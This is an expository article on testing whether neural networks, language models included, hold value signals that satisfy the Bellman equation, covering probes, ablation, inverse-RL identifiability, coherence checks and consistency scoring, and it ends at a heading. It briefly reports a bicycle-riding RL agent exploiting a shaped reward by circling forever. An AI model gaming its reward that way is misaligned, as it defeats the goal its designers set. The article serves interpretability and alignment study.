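# Searching neural networks for value functions that obey the Bellman equation

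## Value functions, the Bellman equation and the question asked of networks

A value function maps each situation an agent can be in to the total reward the agent can expect from then on. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. The value of a situation depends on the values of the situations that can follow it. For example, if a chess player has a move that leads to a forced win, the position before the move is also winning, so a program that rates the two positions very differently has misjudged at least one of them. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, expresses this relation.

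Many neural networks play games or work through long problems step by step, although nobody specified how good each intermediate situation is. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, look for internal numbers that behave like a value function and check whether they satisfy the Bellman equation. Neuroscientists have searched for similar signals in brains, chiefly among the neurons that release dopamine. Part of the interest comes from an argument that, under the right conditions, satisfying the equation indicates that a system has long-range goals.

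### States, actions and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), a standard textbook, describes an agent and an environment that interact in steps. At each step the agent is in a state and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. In chess, the state is the position and the action is a move. The reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s.

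The theory assumes that a state contains everything about the past that bears on the future. Real agents often observe less than that and must fill in the rest from memory, so a researcher who studies one must first decide what to count as its state. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition for language models, in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Often the only reward comes when a grader scores the finished answer. In this end-reward case, every step before the last earns zero.

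The return is the sum of all rewards from some step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. A discount below 1 also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end.

The value function V(s) is the expected return if the agent starts in state s and follows its policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Both depend on the policy. The same chess position, for example, is worth more to a grandmaster than to a beginner. The state that ends an episode has value zero, because no reward can follow it.

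### The two Bellman equations and the TD error

A small example shows how values constrain each other. State A leads to state B, and B leads to the end of the episode. The step out of A earns nothing, the step out of B earns 1, and γ is 0.9. Then V(B) = 1 and V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Computing V(A) does not require following the episode to its end, because V(B) already accounts for the rewards from B onward.

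The Bellman expectation equation generalises that step:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here r is the reward for the step from s, s′ is the next state, and E is an average over the actions the policy might take and the ways the environment might respond. The textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* has a five-by-five grid on which an agent moves north, south, east or west at random, with γ = 0.9. The centre square has value 0.7, its neighbours have values 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7, and moving between them earns no reward. The neighbours' average is 0.75, which multiplied by 0.9 gives 0.675, or 0.7 after rounding. One can run this check at any square without looking at the rest of the grid. Once the policy, the rewards and the environment's behaviour are fixed, only the true V passes the check everywhere.

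The Bellman optimality equation replaces the policy's average action with the best one:

V⋆(s) = max over a of E[r + γV⋆(s′)]

The Bellman expectation and optimality equations can give different values for the same state. Suppose the agent in state A can also stop at once and collect 0.5, so that Q(A, continue) = 0.9 and Q(A, stop) = 0.5. Then V(A) is 0.7 if the agent chooses by flipping a coin and 0.9 if it always takes the better option. A value of 0.7 found inside a network would be correct under the expectation equation for the coin-flipping agent, but 0.2 too low under the optimality equation. Any test of consistency therefore has to specify which policy the values describe.

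The Bellman equation can't be solved exactly for most interesting tasks. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving its optimality equation would have taken thousands of years on the computers of their day. In practice, agents use approximate value functions, so some deviation from the equation is normal, and the useful measurement is the size of that deviation.

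The temporal-difference error, or TD error, measures the misfit on one observed step:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

In the plain chain from A to B, if a network stores the correct V(B) = 1 but has V(A) = 0.5, the TD error on the step from A to B is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4. The positive error means that the stored V(A) was too low. Sutton (1988) introduced a family of learning methods based on this error. In the simplest of them, the agent adds a fraction of the error to V(s) after every step. With a fraction of one half, V(A) rises from 0.5 to 0.7 on the first pass and to 0.8 on the second, and it approaches 0.9 with further passes.

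An agent that learns this way can do so before it knows the outcome. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a later chapter of the textbook, illustrates this with a driver who forecasts the remaining time at each stage of the trip home. The reward is the elapsed time in minutes, with no discount. On leaving the highway, the driver expects 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later, stuck behind a truck, the driver expects another 10. The TD error is 10 + 10 − 15 = 5 minutes, and it is available while the driver is still on the road. Over the whole trip, the errors are 10, −5, 5, 3 and 0. They add up to 13, the difference between the first forecast of 30 minutes and the actual 43. In general, if the estimates are held fixed, the (discounted) TD errors along a path sum to the error of the estimate at its start.

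A TD error on a single step does not prove that the values are inconsistent, because chance also produces errors. Suppose A leads to B only half the time and otherwise ends the episode with nothing. The correct V(A) is then 0.45, and the TD error is +0.45 when B follows and −0.45 when it does not, which averages to zero. The average TD error at a given state is called the Bellman residual, and the Bellman equation requires it to be zero. An experimenter who sees each state only once must estimate the residual from a single TD error.

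### Critics, and value functions nobody asked for

Some agents have a value function because their designers built one in. In actor-critic methods, one part of the system (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates value. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes how this works in PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used training algorithm. The critic predicts the long-term return from the current state. The algorithm compares the actual reward with that prediction and makes actions that do better than predicted more likely. Researchers can read the critic's estimate directly from its output, so they don't have to search for a value function, but they still have to measure whether it is consistent.

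Finding a value function in a network that was not trained to predict value would be a discovery. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, who trained PPO agents to play the video game Pong, suspected that a network that only outputs moves might still need to represent value internally to choose them. They mostly studied an agent whose actor and critic are separate networks. In agents where the two share layers, a value signal in those layers may just be part of the critic's computation. But nothing in training directly rewards a separate actor for predicting value, so a value signal found there needs another explanation. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports something analogous to a value function inside a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

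The question is sharper for language models, because many of them never had a critic. Pretraining on text doesn't use one. Critics take a lot of compute to train, and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular method for teaching models to reason, doesn't use one either. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores each, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the standard deviation. In the usual version, every token in an answer gets this same number as its credit.

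Asadulaev and colleagues argue that training of this kind still involves a value function. To compute how to adjust the model, the algorithm passes a signal backward through the network. They show that, under a continuous approximation of text generation, this signal equals on average the gradient of the value function, which is the direction in which a small change of state would most increase future reward. For real text, which comes in discrete tokens, the match is approximate and gets worse as the model's choice of next token becomes more random. Their result concerns the training computation and leaves open whether the finished model, while writing an answer, carries an estimate of how well things are going. *The Value Axis* (2026) examines this question in the language model Qwen3-8B.

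### Probes, sparse autoencoders, ablation and steering

A network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called its activations. Four methods for reading or changing these numbers recur in the search for value functions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys all four and their weaknesses.

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some quantity from a network's activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the term to Alain and Bengio in 2017. To look for value, the researcher runs the agent through many states, records the activations h at one layer, and labels each state with the return that followed or with a critic's output. A linear probe computes w·h + b, and training adjusts w and b to match the labels while leaving the network unchanged. If the probe also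 predicts well on new states, a simple formula can recover value from the activations, though later layers may not use it. A flexible probe may compute value itself, so Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes and a control in which the same kind of probe is trained on random labels. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe trained to keep TD errors small, in which case some of the consistency between its predictions for successive states comes from the probe's own training.

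Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for more specific units. The method needs no labels. An encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of features, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Training penalises both the squared error of the reconstruction and the total size of the feature activations. The second penalty pushes most features to zero on any given input, so the reconstruction depends on the few that remain. The researcher then looks at which inputs activate a feature, and can check whether it rises and falls with expected reward or with TD error. Features can duplicate or absorb one another, and a label such as "value feature" is a hypothesis until an experiment supports it.

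Ablation tests whether a network relies on a signal by removing it. The researcher sets some activations to zero or to their average, lets the rest of the computation run as usual, and measures how much the behaviour changes. If a probe has found a direction w that carries value, the researcher can remove that direction by subtracting from h its component along w. A large drop in performance is evidence that the network relied on the removed signal, provided the ablation did not damage other information. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence that the network did not rely on the signal, because it may hold the same information in a second place.

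Steering a network means adding a chosen direction v to its activations h. The direction might be a probe's weights, or the difference between average activations in states that led to a win and states that led to a loss. The network then runs with h + αv, where α sets the strength. If v encodes the value of one action and the agent relies on it, a positive α should make that action more likely. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that works on one task may fail on another, and that an intervention can change behaviour by disturbing several features at once.

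### Three questions

Probes and sparse autoencoders can provide evidence on whether a network contains a value-like signal. The main worry is that they will pick up some other quantity that happens to rise and fall with value, such as the number of moves left or the position of a ball.

To test whether a network's values fit together across states, the researcher reads the signal at successive states and computes TD errors. If a probe read 1 at B and 0.5 at A, the signal would rank the states correctly, since B is worth more than A, but the 0.4 misfit would remain. A signal can therefore correlate well with reward and still have poor consistency across states.

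Only an intervention such as ablation or steering can show whether a value signal drives choice, and a signal may not drive choice even when it is accurate. In *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026), three language models navigated a small grid with obstacles. In 34 to 58% of the states evaluated, depending on the model, a linear probe on the model's activations identified the best move but the model preferred a worse one. The reverse, in which the model chose correctly but the probe was wrong, happened in under 2% of states.

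## What the Bellman equation rules out and what it lets through

Whether a set of values satisfies the Bellman equation depends on the rewards, and a researcher studying a trained network often does not know which rewards, if any, its values refer to. If the researcher can choose the rewards after seeing the values, every set of values satisfies the equation, so the equation is a test only when something restricts the rewards.

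### With the reward left free, any values fit

In the chain from the previous section, A leads to B, B leads to the end, and γ is 0.9. The correct values are V(A) = 0.9 and V(B) = 1. Suppose a probe reads 5 at A and −2 at B instead. These readings are far from the correct values, but they satisfy the Bellman equation under different rewards. At A, the equation is 5 = r + 0.9 × (−2), which holds if the reward for the step out of A is 6.8. At B, the equation holds if the reward for the step out of B is −2.

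The same repair works everywhere. Set r(s) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] at each state, and the Bellman residual is zero by construction.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that observing the agent's behaviour doesn't narrow down the possible value functions, even though the rewards have to explain its choices as well as its values. They work with entropy regularisation, a common variant of reinforcement learning that adds a bonus for keeping the agent's choices random. At each step the agent receives f(s,a) − λ log π(a|s), where f is the ordinary reward and λ sets the size of the bonus. Behaviour reveals more in this setting than it does without the bonus. A plain maximiser usually takes one action in each state, so its choices don't show how close the alternatives were. Under entropy regularisation, the best policy gives every action some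 probability, and the probabilities show how much better one action is than another.

The optimality equation becomes a "soft" one:

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), where Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

As λ shrinks towards zero, the right-hand side turns into the usual maximum. The optimal policy is π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ).

Now pick any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, any discount below 1, and any function v at all. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues states that exactly one reward function makes π optimal and v its value function:

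f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

The formula comes from taking the logarithm of the optimal policy and solving for f, so no other reward can work. This one does work, because substituting it into Q gives Q(s,a) = v(s) + λ log π(a|s), so exp(Q(s,a)/λ) equals π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ). Since the probabilities sum to 1, summing over the actions gives exp(v(s)/λ), and the soft equation returns v(s).

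It remains to show that the soft equation has no second solution. Let V be the optimal value function for this reward and let g = (V − v)/λ. Substituting f into the soft equation gives

exp(g(s)) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s′)])

The right-hand side is γ times an average of g, so g(s) can't be lower than γ times the smallest value of g or higher than γ times the largest. At the state where g is smallest, this means min g ≥ γ min g, and since γ is below 1, min g can't be negative. By the same argument at the state where g is largest, max g can't be positive. So g is zero everywhere, and V = v.

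Suppose the agent at A can also stay at A. It moves on with probability 0.8 and stays with probability 0.2, λ = 1, and the values are still the absurd 5 and −2. The formula assigns a reward of log 0.8 + 5 + 1.8 = 6.58 to moving on and log 0.2 + 5 − 4.5 = −1.11 to staying. The Q values are 4.78 and 3.39, and log(exp(4.78) + exp(3.39)) is 5, as required.

Cao and colleagues also give a counting argument. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 unknown rewards. A policy supplies three independent probabilities per state, or 300 numbers. That leaves 100 numbers free, one per state, and these are the value function. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) describes the same family of rewards. It selects one member by adding a least-squares criterion, so the behaviour alone still doesn't determine the reward.

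The theorem also applies to language models. A language model outputs a number, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities with a formula of the same shape as the optimal policy above, so one can read the logits as Q values and solve for the rewards. *From r to Q* (2024) concludes that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward on tokens, and *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) proves the same proposition. Adding a constant to all the logits at one point in the text changes no probabilities, and that constant is the free v(s). Because the result also covers a network with random weights, it is no evidence that training has given a model a goal. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a stronger claim by Li and colleagues, that ordinary next-token training leaves a usable general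 reward model in the logits. That claim needs the further assumption that the people who wrote the training text were near-optimal at whatever the reward measures.

Observing a second agent can help determine the reward. Cao and colleagues consider two agents that share a reward function but have different discounts, or act in environments that respond differently to their actions. Subtracting one agent's equation from the other's cancels the reward and leaves linear equations in the two value functions. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant. Restricting the reward also helps. In episodes of fixed length with a known final reward, the values before the end remain as unconstrained as before if the other rewards can vary over time. If those rewards must be the same function at every step, and the actions lead to sufficiently varied paths,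 only a constant remains undetermined.

### Wentworth's end-reward check

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a more drastic restriction, which is to allow no reward at all before the end. He made the proposal in a comment on a post by Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*. They wanted to measure how far a policy pursues a goal, and had run into the problem that every policy is optimal for some reward function. Their own answer involved a classifier, which a later section describes. Wentworth pointed out that if an agent cares only about the far future, then nothing it does now earns a reward, and its values should satisfy

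V(s) = max over a of E[V(s′)]

One of the authors objected that, given only a policy and an environment without rewards, some value function always fits. Wentworth replied that this is true only if the equation allows a payoff at every step. Without the payoff, some policies fit no value function. Suppose an agent moves from A to B and then from B back to A, though it could have stayed at either. The first move implies V(B) > V(A) and the second implies V(A) > V(B).

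Two weeks later he worked the idea out in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024), using a number game. The player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns. On each turn the player chooses one of four operations:

- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise do nothing
- add 2
- subtract 1
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1

An operation that would take the number out of range does nothing. The score depends only on the final number, and is set by a table that can assign any points to any number.

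The value of a number at a given turn is the best final score that the player can still reach from it. If the table simply awards n points for the number n, then 97 with one turn left has value 99, because the player can add 2. Earlier values follow by working backwards. From 23 after five turns, the four operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so

V(23, 5) = max[V(23, 6), V(25, 6), V(22, 6), V(70, 6)]

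The points table does not appear in this equation. It is used only at turn 10, where the value of each number is its score. So if someone's stored values are 60 for V(23, 5) and 40, 45, 30 and 50 for the four successors, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the player was trying to achieve. The check is attractive for neural networks because a researcher can run it on a few neighbouring states without knowing the goal, and because stored values can fail it.

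A system can act on values that fail the check and still maximise a function of the final state, so Wentworth's conclusion that it cannot is slightly too strong. For example, doubling every value at turn 6 and leaving the others alone breaks the equation, but the largest of the four successor values is still the largest, so the player makes the same moves and gets the same score. Showing that the behaviour is suboptimal requires looking at the choices themselves.

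His example of choices that the Bellman equation rules out is a cycle. An agent that has a cookie at time 1 always takes an action that leaves it with a carrot at time 2, although it could have kept the cookie. Likewise, it always goes from a carrot to a pizza and from a pizza to a cookie. At time 2 the carrot must then be worth more than the cookie, the pizza more than the carrot, and the cookie more than the pizza, which is impossible. If the agent may choose either way between equally good options, the contradiction disappears because the three foods can all have the same value. But with enough such cycles, every outcome must have the same value, and a value function like that is compatible with any behaviour.

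Wentworth's August 2024 follow-up, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, works out exactly which policies are ruled out when every action has a certain result. Suppose two states at the same time step both allow a move to A or B, and the policy picks A from one and B from the other. If the policy is optimal, V(A) must equal V(B), so the final states it reaches from A and from B must be equally good. If chains of such equalities connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only for an agent that is indifferent between them. If the final states fall into separate groups, one can rank the groups by the policy's choices between them, and the policy is optimal with those ranks as values.

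The simplest policy that fails is one that never moves. If the agent can reach every state from every other but always stays where it is, then every state has to be the best one. But if rewards can be chosen freely at each step, even a rock maximises something. Wentworth compares the situation to electric fields. For any field, some arrangement of charges produces it, but only certain fields are possible in a region without charges, and one can check a field there without knowing where the charges are.

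The theorem also has a version for imperfect agents. If a policy comes within ε of the best achievable value but chooses inconsistently between A and B, the values of A and B differ by at most about ε. Wentworth writes that random transitions are easy to add, but uncertainty about the current state "completely destroys the proof", because a value function over earlier states no longer makes sense.

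The check also covers only goals that are entirely about the far future. A commenter on the first post gave the example of a man who wants to get out of debt eventually and to act honourably at all times. Acting honourably is a reward at every step, so he may fail the check even though he is pursuing a long-term goal. A failure therefore shows that the agent cares about something besides the far future, not that it has no long-term goals.

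In the discussion under Xu, Ngo and Soto's post, the reply to Wentworth accepted his point and suggested a way to use it. The suggestion was to draw a boundary around a part of the environment where no reward arrives and look at how the policy leaves. The policy should take the shortest path to whichever exit it uses. For any two exits, there should be some number k such that it prefers the first unless the second is at least k steps closer, and these preferences should rank all the exits. The number k reflects discounting. At γ = 0.9, an exit worth 1 beats an exit worth 0.8 that is two steps closer, because 0.9² is 0.81, but it loses if the other is three steps closer, because 0.9³ is about 0.73. So an agent that leaves by different exits from different starting points is not necessarily inconsistent.

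### Environments in which every policy passes

A policy can contradict itself only if it faces the same options more than once. Another commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* noticed that this never happens in some environments. The commenter argued that every deterministic policy passes if the agent can never return to a state and only one path leads to each state, so that the possible histories branch like a tree.

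Any policy, however senseless, is optimal for some choice of final values. Let the value of each final state be minus the number of times the path to it from the start departs from the policy. A state reached after two departures then has value −2, because following the policy from there adds no more. The policy's choice leads to another state of value −2, and every other choice leads to a state of value −3. The same reasoning applies at every state, so the Bellman equation holds everywhere and the policy always picks the best option.

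Language models have this structure when the state is the text so far, because only one sequence of tokens leads to a given text. So any language model that always picks its top token passes. The commenter suspected that the result extends to random policies, and under entropy regularisation it does. With no reward before the end and no discount, v(s′) must equal v(s) + λ log π(a|s) under the formula of Cao and colleagues. In a tree, this holds if the value of each text is λ times the logarithm of the probability that the model writes it. Every model that samples its text is then optimal for a final reward that is higher for texts it was already more likely to write.

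This objection applies to policies, where the researcher is free to invent values that fit, but not to measured values. If a probe reads 0.9 after some text and 0.2 after every possible next token, the equation fails even in a tree. To test choices, researchers can try to merge texts that leave the model in the same situation, such as two orderings of the same steps in a proof, so that the same choice comes up repeatedly. The commenter suggested defining states by the model's picture of the world, but warned that this gets complicated quickly.

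### Any forecast passes the expectation equation

Measured values face a different problem. Suppose a chess player's opponent is equally likely to castle or to attack. After castling the probability of a draw is 0.6, and after an attack it is 0.2. Before the opponent moves, the probability of a draw must be 0.4. In general, the probability of any final event E equals the average of its later probabilities:

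P(E|s) = Σ P(s′|s) P(E|s′), with the sum taken over the next states s′

This is the Bellman expectation equation with γ = 1, no reward before the end, and a final reward of 1 if E happens. The agent doesn't have to want E. The probabilities that the agent wins, that it loses, and that the game lasts an even number of moves all satisfy the equation. So does the expected value of any quantity measured at the end of the game, such as the number of pieces left on the board. The probability of an event in the middle of the game, such as the loss of a queen, also satisfies it as long as the state records whether the event has happened yet.

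A network that only predicts how other people's games end would therefore pass, even though it makes no choices. So would a perfect forecast of Sunday's rain, tracked from Thursday to Saturday. Satisfying the expectation equation is good evidence that a signal is a consistent forecast of something. A later section discusses whether passing any version of the equation is evidence of agency.

A forecast can still fail if it describes another agent's behaviour. Suppose a model learns from the coin-flipping agent in the previous section, for which A was worth 0.7. An agent that uses the model's forecasts to choose will always take the better option and earn 0.9 instead of the forecast 0.7. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (2025) studies this kind of mismatch in models that generate actions when given a goal. It treats coherence and optimality as separate properties and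 discusses a widely used fix, fine-tuning the agent on its own actions.

### What the optimality equation adds

The Bellman optimality equation is harder to satisfy because it compares the action the agent takes with the ones it doesn't take. Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. Action 1 leads to a win with probability 0.8, a draw with 0.1 and a loss with 0.1. Action 2 leads to a win with probability 0.3, a draw with 0.5 and a loss with 0.2. The agent takes action 1, so its accurate forecasts for the current state are in the first column below. The optimality equation requires each forecast to equal the larger of the two values in its row.

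| Final event | Action 1 (taken) | Action 2 | Optimality equation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win | 0.8 | 0.3 | passes |
| Draw | 0.1 | 0.5 | fails by 0.4 |
| Loss | 0.1 | 0.2 | fails by 0.1 |
| Win or draw | 0.9 | 0.8 | passes |
| Win or loss | 0.9 | 0.5 | passes |

All five forecasts satisfy the expectation equation. The optimality equation rules out the draw and the loss, since an agent that wanted either would have taken action 2. The other three forecasts satisfy both equations, so the optimality equation doesn't determine whether the agent wants to win, to avoid losing, or just for the game to have a winner.

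More goals remain possible than the table suggests. Let a win be worth w, a draw d and a loss 0. Action 1 is at least as good as the alternative whenever 0.8w + 0.1d ≥ 0.3w + 0.5d, or w ≥ 0.8d. So an agent that slightly prefers a draw to a win, with d = 1.2 and w = 1, would also take action 1, because its expected value is 0.92, against 0.90 for the alternative.

More decisions narrow the range. Suppose that in another position the agent chooses a move with probabilities of 0.5 for a win, 0.1 for a draw and 0.4 for a loss over a move with 0.2 for a win and 0.8 for a draw. This rules out "win or draw", which gives the chosen move 0.6 and the rejected move 1. It also rules out the ordinary chess score of half a point for a draw, which gives them 0.55 and 0.6. Winning still fits the agent's choice, with 0.5 for the chosen move and 0.2 for the rejected one, and so does "win or loss", with 0.9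 and 0.2.

Some ambiguity remains after any number of decisions. An agent that values a win at 1 and a loss at 0 behaves exactly like one that values a win at 10 and a loss at 5, if the value of a draw is rescaled in the same way. Without chance or discounting, the values are even less constrained, because only the ranking of the final states matters. For example, cubing every value in Wentworth's number game leaves all the equations true.

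The extra power also creates practical difficulties. The researcher needs to know what the signal would read after action 2, which the agent didn't take, so the network has to process positions that it would normally avoid. The researcher must also know or estimate how likely each action is to lead to each state, which the next section covers.

The optimality equation also doesn't rule out forecasts of events that the agent can't influence. If the chance of rain on Sunday is 0.3 whatever the agent does, then the maximum over its actions is 0.3 too, so the forecast satisfies the equation.

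### Constant values and shaped rewards

A signal can also pass without containing any information about how good a state is. With no reward before the end and no discount, V(s) = 7 in every state satisfies both Bellman equations. A discount of 0.9 excludes this solution, because 7 is not 0.9 × 7. But if every episode lasts the same number of steps, 0.9 raised to the number of steps left satisfies both equations whatever the agent does, so a network that only counts the remaining moves may contain a signal that passes. A test should therefore require the signal to differ between states that the agent can choose between at the same step. It should also compare the residual with how much the signal varies, because a signal that barely changes will always have a small residual.

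Reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to help an agent learn, produces a subtler kind of ambiguity. Careless shaping changes what the agent should do. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a simulated bicycle that should ride to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for steps in the right direction. A step forward and a step back then give a total reward of 1, so the bicycle does better by circling forever than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that their bicycle-riding agent circled in this way, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

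Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found in 1999 how to avoid the problem. Give each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. In the bicycle example a step back now costs an extra 3, so circling gains nothing. The optimal policies stay the same in every environment. To see why, subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the optimality equation and rearrange:

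V(s) − Φ(s) = max over a of E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the optimality equation for the shaped reward, and its solution is V − Φ. As Klassen notes, the same subtraction works for the value function of any fixed policy.

For example, the readings of 5 and −2 at the start of this section are the true values of A and B, shaped with Φ(A) = −4.1 and Φ(B) = 3. The formula of Cao and colleagues has the same structure, since v(s) − γE[v(s′)] is a shaping term with potential −v. Ng, Harada and Russell describe changes to the reward that are harmless in every environment, while Cao and colleagues describe all the rewards that explain one policy in one environment.

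If the potential equals the optimal value function V, the shaped value is zero in every state, and the reward for each step becomes r + γV(s′) − V(s), the TD error of the original problem. An agent trained on this reward could behave optimally by looking one step ahead, with no value function for a probe to find.

Allowing a reward only at the last step removes most of this freedom. The shaping term must then be zero on every earlier step, so Φ(s) must equal γΦ(s′) for every possible move. Along any path, Φ must therefore stay constant if there is no discount, or grow by a factor of 1/γ at each step if there is one. If the term only has to be zero on average, Φ can also be a forecast of something outside the agent's control. For example, a signal equal to the probability of winning plus the probability of rain on Sunday would satisfy the optimality equation exactly.

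## Measuring consistency from a network's activations

The Bellman equation uses a single value for each state, but a recording from a network contains thousands of activations per state, in no particular units. To compute a consistency score, a researcher must turn the activations into a candidate value, put it on the same scale as the reward, and collect steps to check it on. A poor choice at any stage can make a consistent signal fail the check or an inconsistent one pass.

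### From activations to a candidate value

The candidate starts as a raw reading x(s), which may be the activation of a single neuron, a sparse-autoencoder feature or the output of a probe. The researcher takes this reading from the same layer at the same point in every step, for example just before the agent acts, and then splits the recorded episodes into a calibration set and a test set. Each episode should stay entirely within one set, because neighbouring states are often nearly identical and a probe fitted to one will do well on the next.

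Calibration turns the reading x(s) into a value, V(s) = c·x(s) + b. In the chain from A to B, where the correct values are 0.9 and 1 and γ is 0.9, suppose a neuron reads 3.8 at A and 4.0 at B. Used directly as values, these readings give TD errors of −0.2 and −3. With c = 0.5 and b = −1, they become 0.9 and 1, and both errors are zero. But two free constants can fit any two different readings, so a fit on two states is not evidence that the neuron encodes the value. The constants therefore have to be fitted on the calibration episodes and the score computed on the test episodes.

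The simplest way to choose c and b is to regress the observed returns on x. Choosing them to minimise the residual is riskier, because setting both to 0 gives any signal a perfect score on steps without reward. If the researcher doesn't know the reward and there is no discount, calibration is unnecessary on the steps before the end, since b cancels and c only multiplies the residual. Dividing the residual by the spread of the signal then removes c.

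With a discount, the offset matters, because adding b to every value changes the residual by (1 − γ)b. The discount used in training is a natural first choice for γ, although the network's signal may follow a different one. A researcher who doesn't know the right discount can try several on the calibration episodes, but should report the scores for all of them. A low γ makes the test easier to pass. At γ = 0, the equation only requires the signal to predict the next reward, so a detector of imminent reward passes.

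For the expectation equation, the test steps should come from the agent's own policy. They should include the last step of each episode, where the next value is zero by definition and, in the end-reward case, the reward arrives. For the optimality equation, the researcher needs a simulator that can return to a saved state, to try every action from there and read the signal after each. The researcher needs to try each action several times and average its results before taking the maximum across actions. If two actions each lead to a value of 0 or 1 with equal chance, the correct maximum is 0.5, but taking the larger result from one try of each gives 0.75 on average.

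### Squared TD errors and double sampling

Scoring consistency by the average squared TD error penalises correct values when transitions are random. Suppose state S leads with equal probability to W, worth 1, or L, worth 0, with no reward on the way and no discount. The correct V(S) is 0.5, so the TD error is always +0.5 or −0.5, and its mean square is 0.25. A function that wrongly gives all three states the same value scores a perfect 0.

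In general,

mean squared TD error = (Bellman residual)² + variance of (r + γV(s′))

When the state and action determine the reward, the second term is γ² times the variance of the next value, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) derives. *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues, 2023) shows that this bias persists even with infinite samples unless the environment is deterministic. For state values, randomness in the agent's policy has the same effect, so the bias also arises in a language model that samples its tokens.

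Including the end of the episode excludes the constant function but doesn't fix the bias. If the episode ends after W with a reward of 1 and after L with a reward of 0, the correct values have a total squared error of 0.25 per episode, all of it from the first step. If the value of W is instead 0.75 and the value of L is 0.25, the TD errors are ±0.25 on both steps, and the total squared error is 0.125. The wrong values have half the error because squaring favours values that lie close together.

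The standard remedy is double sampling, which *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits to Baird in 1995. The researcher draws two independent next steps from the same state and multiplies their TD errors. Because the draws are independent, the chance parts average out and the mean product equals the squared residual. With the correct values, the product at S is 0.25 half the time and −0.25 the other half, which averages to zero. With the wrong values it also averages to zero at S, but it is always 0.0625 at W and L, so the correct values now have the lower average overall. A single product can be negative, so the measure has to be averaged over many samples.

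The same paper notes that most systems can't supply a second sample without a simulator or a way to return to an earlier state. Researchers who study networks can often get one by reloading a saved game or having a language model continue the same text twice. With a language model, they can also read the signal after each likely next token and weight the readings by the model's probabilities, which gives the residual almost directly.

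When only a fixed set of recorded episodes is available, Zitovsky and colleagues train a second model to predict the target r + γ max Q(s′,a′) from the current state and action. A model trained on squared error learns the average of its target, so the gap between the candidate value and this prediction estimates the residual. They train the model on 80% of the episodes and compute the gap on the other 20%. In *Borrowing From the Future*, Zhu and Ying (2019) instead use a later part of the same episode to approximate a second sample of the next state, which works if the probabilities of different state changes vary slowly from state to state.

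Double sampling doesn't remove errors in the readout. If a probe adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each state, the mean product rises by about 0.01, because both TD errors contain the same V(s). A noisy probe can therefore make a consistent network look inconsistent. Fitting two probes on separate calibration episodes and taking one TD error from each removes the noise that comes from fitting.

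### Baselines

A residual of 0.02 means little on its own. Dividing the mean squared residual by the variance of the candidate value makes signals comparable. The researcher can then run the whole procedure again on signals that should do worse:

- the same kind of readout, fitted to a copy of the network with random weights
- a simple quantity such as the step number or the piece count, calibrated against the same returns
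- the original signal, with each next state swapped for one from another episode at the same step

The comparison with the random network matters most for a probe trained to keep TD errors small. If swapping the next states barely changes the score, the signal hardly depends on how the episode is going.

### A small residual can hide a large value error

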